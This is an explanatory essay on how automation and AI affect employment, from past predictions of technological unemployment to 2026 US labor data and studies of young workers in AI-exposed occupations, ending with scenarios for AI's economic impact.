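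Keynes was right about production. BLS reports that output per hour in American business has grown 2.2 percent a year since 1947. It is now about five and a half times as high, so work that took 40 hours then takes a little over seven. But Americans took most of the gain as more and better goods rather than as free time. The Conversable Economist blog post *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) argues that few of them would accept the housing or health care of an earlier era in exchange for a shorter week. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, adds in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the gains after that. Workers whose pay had barely grown could not easily afford to work less.

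### The automation scare of the 1960s

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists and academics, made a much gloomier forecast. In a memorandum to President Johnson, they argued that computers and self-regulating machines were creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labor. They pointed out that productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960 and that unemployment had not fallen below 5.5 percent. They estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs, twice the official number of unemployed. They expected almost no new private-sector jobs in the coming years and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

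President Johnson proposed the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress on March 9, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), before the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote to him on March 22. The proposal was therefore not a response to this memorandum, although writers sometimes describe the commission as one. The commission did reject the committee's view, concluding in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that "technology eliminates jobs, not work."

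The commission blamed high unemployment on weak demand. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labor force, after allowing for any fall in working hours. Between 1953 and 1960, output grew by 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

Job growth after Congress cut taxes in 1964 supported the commission's view. Employment grew by 1.8 million within a year. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by the time the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). The Ad Hoc Committee had expected little improvement for Black workers, but the commission found that they and other disadvantaged groups got more than their share of the new jobs. Spending on the Vietnam War also helped, so the gains were not due to peacetime policy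 alone.

The commission projected that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975 if unemployment was 3 percent. About 86 million did, even though a deep recession had pushed unemployment above 8 percent. But Congress had asked the commission to look only ten years ahead, and its reasoning could not rule out technological unemployment after that. Its members thought that any invention likely to matter within ten years was already in commercial development, because major discoveries took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps five more to affect the economy.

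The commission also agreed with the committee more than its famous slogan suggests. It recommended an income floor for people who could not work and public jobs for people employers would not hire even in a strong economy.

### Simon, Leontief and the computer

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be capable within 20 years "of doing any work a man can do." Machines could not do this by 1985. But Simon didn't predict mass unemployment, and he thought the fear of automation distracted people from real problems.

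Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate, did expect machines to reduce the need for workers. He wrote in 1982 that computers were taking over the functions of the human nervous system, and that labor would probably lose its place as the main factor of production. He also thought unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next. The unemployment rate passed 10 percent that September, but it has since fallen to 5.5 percent or lower several times. Around the same time, the British professor Tom Stonier predicted that by the early 21st century the economy would need no more than 10 percent of the labor force.

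Leontief's own modeling was less alarming. In a 1986 book, he and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, though they said this depended on how the economy performed.

Leontief was closer to the truth about who would gain from automation. He described an Iowa farm family that had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week. Machines reduced the family's hours and the value of its labor, but its income rose because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist objects that about 90 percent of such a family's neighbors had to leave farming. Still, the example helps explain how automation can make a country richer while leaving many workers behind, as happened when American wage inequality grew after 1980.

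### The 47 percent estimate

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgments to 702. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. That number would also depend on wages, regulation and whether firms found the machines worth buying.

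Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9 percent in a study for the OECD. They used surveys of what individual workers did, because people with the same job title often do different things. Suppose 80 of 100 bookkeepers also spend much of their time advising clients. Researchers who assess the occupation as a whole might count all 100 jobs as automatable, while those who assess each worker's tasks might count only 20.

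Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, but people often cite the 47 percent figure as one. Even a Bureau of Labor Statistics study describes it as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 percent over 20 years, which would be about 27 percent per decade. Occupations that shrank by at least 25 percent per decade between 1999 and 2018 accounted for only 9 percent of jobs in 1999.

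The same study tracked 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs at risk from robots and AI. The table shows how employment changed in some of them.

| Occupation | Change in jobs, 2008–2018 |
|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +49.4% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +29.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +8.9% |
| Retail salespersons | +0.5% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −28.3% |
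| Computer programmers | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.5% |
| All occupations in the economy | +6.6% |

Together, the supposedly endangered occupations grew slightly faster than the rest of the economy. Most of the occupations with the largest declines were already shrinking before 2008, so modern AI is unlikely to have started the decline. These figures are good evidence that the alarm of the early 2010s was premature, but they are weak evidence about the effects of generative AI, which arrived later.

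### Radiologists and elevator operators

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Chicago Booth Review reports that radiologists are in short supply and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month. But AI has become common in their work. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumors and draft reports.

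Radiologists also check scans against a patient's history, decide what is urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the final report. The amount of work available to them depends on two things:

radiologist hours = number of scans × radiologist time per scan

If AI cuts the time per scan by 20 percent and the number of scans grows by 40 percent, hospitals need 12 percent more radiologist hours. Part of the actual growth in demand came from an aging population, so the shortage of radiologists doesn't prove that AI created jobs for them. Hinton's advice was still bad, because the shortage would be worse if hospitals had followed it.

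The same equation explains why elevator operators disappeared. New technology had created the occupation, as builders learned to put up tall buildings. ITIF counts no operators in the United States in 1860 and 497 in 1870, before a long rise to the 1950 peak. Once passengers could press the buttons themselves, the operator's time per ride dropped to zero, so no increase in the number of rides could save the job. The job lasted longest where having an operator was a mark of status, as in the House of Representatives, whose members had elevator operators until the mid-1990s.

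If AI someday handles every part of a radiologist's job, including the final signature, more scans won't protect radiologists either.

### Why total employment held up

Even at their peak, elevator operators were only about one in 500 American workers, so the rest of the economy could easily absorb them. It also absorbed most farm workers, a far larger group, though more slowly and painfully.

These predictions did not come true partly because people spent the money that automation saved them (the productivity effect). Much of that spending went to work that machines did little to speed up. For example, a teacher can't easily teach twice as many children, and the number of American schoolteachers grew by 39 percent between 1980 and 2015, according to ITIF.

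Technology also created new tasks. Jobs related to mobile apps, for example, grew from none in 2007 to 466,000 in 2012.

Shorter hours spread the work among more people. The average workweek in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to just under 42 by the mid-1940s. The same amount of work takes about 60 percent more people at 42 hours a week than at 67.

Firms tend to adopt new technology when business is good. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological change and employment* (1987) reported that firms had laid off relatively few people because of new technology.

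The number of jobs also rose because the population grew, so the increase doesn't by itself show that automation was harmless. The share of people with jobs is a better test, and it rose for women but fell for men. The Ad Hoc Committee warned in 1964 that growing numbers of people were giving up on finding a job. That part of its warning looks more accurate than the rest, at least for men.

### Do failed predictions refute the next one?

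Suppose someone warns that a new machine will cause mass unemployment, and we know only that earlier warnings of this kind were wrong. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the new one is right:

chance = (correct warnings + 1) ÷ (all warnings + 2)

After ten failed predictions and no successes, the chance that the next one comes true is one in twelve. But of the people discussed here, only the Ad Hoc Committee, Leontief and Stonier clearly predicted that the economy would need far fewer workers. With only three failures, the chance rises to one in five, which is too high to be reassuring.

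The rule also treats several warnings as separate tests of the same question when they were not. Keynes wrote during the Depression, the Ad Hoc Committee after a decade of high unemployment, and Leontief in the worst recession since the war. The committee and Leontief seem to have made the same mistake of blaming machines for a slump. Their mistake is a reason to distrust warnings based on the current unemployment rate, but it matters less for warnings based on what machines can do, including those that some AI executives now make.

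Economists know why the earlier warnings failed, and this is a better reason to doubt new ones. Spending grew, and machines couldn't do everything. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment should explain which of these will change.

Reviewing the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in 1966, Leontief imagined a "National (Horse) Commission" reporting in 1907. It would have found that the number of working horses had grown for as long as anyone could remember, and it would have projected more growth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced stagecoaches. By 1960, after cars and tractors had spread, only 3 million horses remained.

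Stronger demand for food would not have kept horses working on farms, because farmers would have met it by buying more tractors. Output per horse would have risen sharply as farms produced more with fewer horses, so rising productivity does not guarantee that workers are still needed. This challenges EPI's view that enough spending can keep people employed, but only if machines can do nearly everything that people can.

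Lower pay would not have kept horses in work. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to feed and does work worth $150, and then tractors reduce the value of that work to $60. The horse can't live on $60 worth of oats, so the farmer would lose money by keeping it. People may always have some work in which they are at the least disadvantage compared with machines, as economists often argue, but that doesn't guarantee the work will pay enough to live on.

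Once engines could pull and carry things more cheaply, horses had nothing to offer except racing and riding. People, unlike horses, have so far been able to learn jobs that machines couldn't do. They can also own machines and vote for governments that share the gains. Leontief joked that horses with stocks and bonds would have prospered long after losing their jobs.

The ability to learn new work protects people only while they can do some of that work better or more cheaply than machines. Earlier machines were specialized. In 2015 Autor could still argue that computers were good at routine tasks with clear rules, while the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense remained "immense." If AI becomes able to do general cognitive work, it could take over many new tasks as soon as they appear. Leontief made a similar argument about computers in 1982 and was at least premature,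 so the argument about AI needs evidence of what current systems can do. But the failure of earlier machines to do this kind of work is weak evidence that AI will fail too.

Past warnings also look more accurate for particular groups of workers than for employment as a whole. Although the national commission was optimistic, it reported that coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. It also described how farm machinery had driven many Black workers from the land into cities just as semiskilled factory jobs were becoming scarce. A prediction of hardship for those workers would have been correct, even though the national unemployment rate later fell below 4 percent.

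A warning can also prove correct much later than expected. In the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that computers would displace large numbers of clerical workers. The country still had 10.7 million clerical workers in 1964, and the commission expected 14.6 million by 1975. Office work's share of employment did fall sharply decades later, by which time someone who trained as a clerk in 1955 could have had a full career.

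That defense can excuse almost any forecast if its supporters are willing to wait. The Ad Hoc Committee said that private employers would soon stop creating jobs, and within two years it was clear that they hadn't. Leontief gave no date for the decline of human labor, so his warning is much harder to refute or use.

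## What the data show about AI and American jobs so far

In November 2026, four years after ChatGPT came out, the American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent. AI has clearly not caused mass unemployment so far. But it could have made it harder for some people to get hired, and the unemployment rate is a poor measure of that.

### Low unemployment and weak hiring

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a percentage point because the labor force (people working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000.

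Rainey adds that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, a misleading figure that other commentators have repeated. The government surveys households and scales up their answers to match the Census Bureau's population estimates. Each January it switches to new population estimates without revising the earlier months. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the latest switch lowered the measured labor force by 1.4 million. The new estimates include fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, most of whom don't.

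An experimental version of the series also applies the new estimates to earlier months. Berger (2026) points out in his newsletter post *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labor force grew by 337,000 over the year by that measure. It had grown by more than a million the year before.

When the labor force grows this slowly, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Employers added an average of 58,000 jobs a month over the six months to November, and the unemployment rate still fell by 0.27 percentage points. Slow job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is eliminating jobs.

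But low unemployment doesn't mean that jobs are easy to find. If the labor force is stable, the unemployment rate settles at a level that depends on two flows:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

Here s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find work each month. The table compares two invented job markets.

| | Workers who become unemployed each month | Unemployed people who find work each month | Unemployment rate | Average search |
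|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving market | 2% | 48% | 4% | 2.1 months |
| Slow-moving market | 1% | 24% | 4% | 4.2 months |

The slow job market, with weak hiring and few layoffs, has the same unemployment rate as the faster one. People with jobs are safer in the slow market, but job seekers have to search twice as long as they would in the faster one. New graduates have no job to keep, so weak hiring hurts them and they don't benefit from the lack of layoffs.

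The American job market in late 2026 looks like the slow kind that economists call "low hire, low fire." In October, employers hired the equivalent of 3.4 percent of their workforce and laid off 1 percent, a layoff rate near its historic low, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Only 2.1 percent of workers quit, a sign that people doubted they could find a better job.

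Half of the unemployed in November had been looking for work for more than 12.2 weeks, the longest median in five years. Berger thinks this looks worse than it is. Unemployment has fallen almost entirely among people who had been searching for 14 weeks or less, which raises the median even though the number of people searching for longer hasn't grown.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking or can't start one. There were 5.7 million of them in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Adding them to the 7.0 million unemployed would raise that month's rate from 4.1 to about 7.2 percent. Many people are in this position even when the economy is strong, so the size of the group doesn't show that AI put them there.

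In October, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two sectors where AI can do much of the work. This seems to contradict the idea that AI is reducing demand for office workers, but the overall hiring rate didn't rise. Research by Wiles and Horton (2025) suggests that AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them, so openings may be a weaker signal of demand for workers than they used to be.

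### The mix of occupations

If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations it can do best should be shrinking. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, checks for this regularly. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the lab's method and first results.

The researchers first compare the churn in occupations since November 2022 with the churn in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. They then sort jobs into groups with high, medium and low AI exposure, which they define as the share of a job's tasks on which ChatGPT could save significant time, and track each group's share of employment. They also look at whether unemployed people increasingly come from exposed jobs.

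In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the acceleration began before the release. The three groups' shares of employment stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 reached much the same result. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the update found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment.

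This is good evidence that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. The Yale researchers write that their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss smaller effects, which they compare to "a small fire starting on the stove."

### Pay and labor's share of income

Hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

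Pay has also fallen behind output, which pushed labor's share of nonfarm business output to a record low of 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour grew 1.7 percentage points faster than real hourly pay over the preceding year. If businesses' own prices rose as fast as consumer prices, that difference lowered labor's share by about 0.9 percentage points.

AI could be one cause of the recent drop in labor's share of income, because a company that buys software instead of hiring someone pays the software's owners rather than a worker. Higher prices could be another, since corporate profits have risen sharply. Weak hiring may also have reduced workers' bargaining power, because a threat to leave is less credible when few employers are hiring. Labor's share had been falling for decades before generative AI existed, so some of the recent drop may be a continuation of that trend.

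*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) attributes some of the weakness in pay to AI. The study, for the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which records the tasks people bring to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Edlich and Slok estimate that real wage growth in the occupations that used AI most declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

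Even if that is right, $28 billion is about 0.1 percent of national income, so it would explain only a small part of the fall in labor's share.

Edlich and Slok attribute their result to AI because they compare the same occupations before and after AI spread. That comparison is valid only if pay in high-use and low-use occupations would have changed at the same rate without AI, and one of their own findings makes that doubtful. They estimate a loss of 24.3 percent for service workers and close to zero for top earners, yet people have used Claude mostly for coding, with writing also overrepresented. Pay at the bottom had also risen unusually fast between 2021 and 2023, so a later slowdown among low-paid workers could be the end of that boom.

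### The Stanford study of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns people aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyze records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies that employ more than 26 million Americans. They follow a fixed set of companies, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published their findings in August 2025 and revised them a year later.

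The researchers measure exposure with ratings from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had the AI model GPT-4 judge how far language models could take over each task in a government database of occupations. Scores run from 0 to 1. A job with ten equally important tasks would score about 0.6 if a chatbot could do much of the work in six of them. The researchers then divide occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

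Employment at these companies grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore agree with Yale that AI has not caused widespread job losses. But employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent, while employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent for those aged 35 to 40.

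The decline among young workers was entirely in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The table shows what happened to every 100 young workers.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All young workers | 100 | 98 | −2% |

If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, it would have risen from 57 to about 63. Instead it fell to 51, and this 19 percent shortfall is the study's headline result. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

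The figure doesn't require any fall in total employment, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. If 5 of the original 57 young workers in exposed occupations had taken less exposed jobs instead, the two groups would have gone from 57 and 43 to 52 and 48. All 100 would still have had work, but the same calculation would give a shortfall of 18 percent, because each move shrinks one group and enlarges the other.

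Such moves probably explain some of the real gap, but they can't explain why total employment fell among young workers while it grew among older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that jobs in less exposed occupations made up for only part of the decline.

### Less hiring, mostly where AI automates tasks

Companies brought down the number of young workers through hiring, which became weaker for young people in exposed occupations than in others, and not by firing more of them. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others.

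The researchers also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies uses of Claude by whether the user hands over a task, such as writing a report, or works with Claude, for instance by asking for comments on a draft. The first kind counts as automation. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points more slowly in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. The difference was 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 50. For workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly worked with Claude.

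AI might hurt young workers more because it is better at written knowledge, such as accounting rules or programming languages, than at knowledge that comes from experience, and new graduates have mostly written knowledge. The payroll data fit this idea, since young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge. But that pattern loses statistical significance once the researchers control for how many people in each occupation went to college.

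State data also provide some evidence. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that used Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that used it least. The states also differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

Young workers' pay has not followed the same pattern as their employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Their data leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers may also be slow to change salaries. Still, the result fits poorly with Edlich and Slok's claim that companies are holding down pay rather than cutting jobs.

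### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. They test rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other ways. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. The first column uses companies that ADP has tracked since 2018, and the second uses a larger sample that starts in 2021.

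| What the comparison takes into account | Companies tracked since 2018 | Companies tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Higher interest rates may have reduced hiring, since the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies often hire less when borrowing is expensive. But higher rates affect occupations such as construction most, and those have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

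**Overhiring by technology companies.** Many of these companies expanded quickly during the pandemic and then cut back. The gap is nearly the same when the data exclude technology companies or computer occupations.

Remote work may explain part of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring, because companies may avoid hiring beginners they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a similar method on payroll records and still found a link with AI. The link also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the two studies disagree about how much it matters.

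Rodgers and Kassens (2026), writing for the St. Louis Fed, argue that young workers are suffering from a general hiring slowdown caused by the business cycle. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later and depend on current hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs exists where no degree is required and among workers aged 18 to 21.

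**Education** is the most serious difficulty. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrinks by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. When they account for all three factors, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The smaller estimates are closer to the truth if something other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates. But if a college degree is mainly a sign that a job uses the written knowledge AI is good at, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent college graduates, so there are no highly educated, minimally exposed jobs to use as a comparison.

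**Trends that began before ChatGPT.** Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when people could do many of these jobs from home. Their advantage among young workers rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A return to normal would not explain the further 17-point fall, which took exposed occupations below their earlier position. But another study, by Frank and colleagues (2026), also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, and whatever caused that decline may have continued after its release.

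### Does the gap exist outside ADP's customers?

The ADP sample overrepresents large companies and manufacturing, and underrepresents retailers, restaurants and hotels. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that runs from 5.5 points less growth in the most exposed occupations to 1.1 points more.

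The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23.1 points in the ADP payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing 24.5 points more in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones, while the ADP data show it growing 7.4 points less.

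Young people who would once have taken office jobs at ADP's customers may now be taking similar jobs at hospitals, schools and government agencies, in which case the payroll study overstates the national loss. But changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for some of the disagreement, especially in those sectors.

The estimates also depend on the method. Earlier versions of the study emphasized a comparison of more and less exposed jobs within the same company, which gave a gap of 13 percent and later 16 percent. After the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations, those results pointed in the same direction but varied more with the details of the method. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI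 caused. They now lead with the simpler figure of 19 percent, which reliably describes ADP's customers but is a poor estimate of how many young Americans AI has kept out of work.

### Other studies of young workers and graduates

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco look for the same pattern in the government's monthly household survey. (Tyler Atkinson is not the Robert Atkinson who runs ITIF.) They use the same exposure ratings but divide occupations into three groups. The employment share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed group fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Other groups' employment held steady or rose.

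That drop of 0.9 points occurred in a group that makes up 9 percent of the labor force. If everyone who accounted for the drop had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.1 points.

Atkinson and Yamco also found no increase in layoffs of young workers in exposed occupations. Instead, fewer people moved straight into these jobs from outside the labor force, as students do after finishing college. The chance of finding an exposed job in the first month of looking has dropped by more than 3 percentage points since late 2023, and the pattern does not match past business cycles. Like the Stanford team, they caution that education or something else related to exposure could be responsible.

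Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau study of government payroll records, Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), which also found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries. But Hyman and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that layoffs have risen among exposed college-educated workers in California, so weak hiring may not be the only change.

Evidence on graduates is more mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by how exposed their usual jobs are to AI. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

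In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates did about as well as before relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common, which gives some support to Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

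Both results can be right. If the most exposed majors make up a fifth of graduates and their employment falls by 5 points, employment among all graduates falls by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. A computer science graduate who works in a shop also counts as employed, although she earns much less than she expected.

### Studies of actual use and adoption

An exposure score measures what AI could do in a job, but employers may not use AI for those tasks. The Yale researchers found little correlation between exposure scores and use of Claude. Ratings made with GPT-4 are also old and may miss tasks that newer AI systems can do.

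In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a study that compared unemployment since late 2022 among workers more and less exposed to AI. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the change in the gap between the two groups was small and statistically insignificant. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but independent researchers have found similar results for unemployment.

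Danish economists could get closer to cause and effect because they had data on which workers and workplaces had adopted AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024. According to Digital Applied, it found no significant effect on pay or hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make this comparison with their U.S. data because ADP keeps its customers' identities secret.

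Data on which companies adopt AI can still mislead about its effect on jobs. A fast-growing company may buy AI while it is hiring, which would make AI look good for employment. A company in trouble may buy AI to cut costs. As with robots, adopters may also take customers and jobs from their competitors. Denmark's labor laws differ from those in the United States, and the study ended before AI agents that work on their own for hours came into wide use.

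The table compares how the studies measure AI and how far they can support a claim about its effects.

| Study | What stands for AI | Outcome | Basis for a claim about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | Exposure and use | Mix of occupations, unemployment | None claimed |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure and use | Employment, hiring, base pay | Weak, because exposed jobs differ in education and earlier trends |
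| Atkinson and Yamco | Exposure | Employment, job finding | Weak, for the same reasons |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Exposure of college majors | First jobs and earnings | Limited, because majors differ in other ways |
| Fairlie and Wu | Timing, exposure | Graduates' unemployment | Moderate, with two comparison groups but no data on adoption |
| Edlich and Slok | Use | Pay, employment | Claimed, but depends on similar earlier trends |
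| Massenkoff and McCrory | Exposure | Unemployment | Weak, because exposed workers differ in other ways |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Adoption | Pay, hours | Stronger, but for Denmark up to 2024 |

None of these studies finds large job losses across a whole economy. Most of the American studies that track young workers' employment, not their unemployment, find a decline in exposed occupations, but they differ on how large it is and whether AI caused it. Edlich and Slok find a loss in pay, while the payroll and Danish studies find little or none.

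### What a lack of effect in national data could miss

A large change for one group can barely show in national figures. In the payroll data, exposed occupations' share of young workers' jobs fell from 57 percent to about 52 percent in three and a half years. Because people aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, the decline lowered exposed occupations' share of total employment by only about half a percentage point. With Yale's method, a shift of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy.

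Unemployment statistics can also mislead because they classify unemployed people by their last job, not the job they are looking for. As Atkinson and Yamco explain, a computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. If her last job was in a café, she is counted as an unemployed café worker, in a group with low AI exposure. Weak hiring of beginners could therefore raise unemployment in the least exposed occupations.

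National totals can also hide losses that new jobs offset. Spending on AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, according to Rainey, and building data centers takes construction workers. If AI eliminated 10,000 office jobs in a month while the investment boom created 10,000 others, payrolls wouldn't change. The office workers might not be able to do the new jobs, many of which would disappear if the boom ended.

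Comparisons between occupations avoid that problem but miss anything that affects every occupation. If displaced office workers applied for jobs in shops and restaurants, pay could fall there too. The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations would then be smaller, even though AI had hurt both groups.

Finally, a statistically insignificant result does not show that the effect is zero. The American Community Survey's estimate of the gap for young workers is consistent with no effect, but also with employment growing 5 points less in exposed occupations over two years. The monthly household survey has even fewer people of a given age in a given occupation.

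## What each view implies for AI and employment

Judging whether the United States has automated too little or too much doesn't settle what AI will do to jobs without further assumptions about AI itself. The country could have automated too slowly for decades and still be about to adopt AI that displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs. Or, even if it has installed too many machines like self-checkouts, the AI it adopts next could cut costs sharply and create plenty of work.

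The past isn't a reliable guide to whose work machines will take over. Furman cites a 2016 White House analysis in which 83 percent of occupations paying less than $20 an hour were at risk from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. Workers now use AI mostly in management, professional, sales and office jobs, many of which pay well.

### The assumptions behind a forecast

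*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, sets out the assumptions a forecast needs. Five describe AI: how many tasks it can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it saves each time, how often it replaces a person instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear for each one it takes over. Two more describe how quickly displaced workers find jobs in other occupations.

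In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI affects only "cognitive" jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up 62 percent of employment. The table shows three scenarios for the start of 2030. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
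| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Historical data can inform some of these assumptions. For instance, the modest scenario's 50 new tasks per 100 automated matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1987 to 2017. But the number in the first row depends on what AI can do and how fast firms adopt it, and no view of past automation provides that number.

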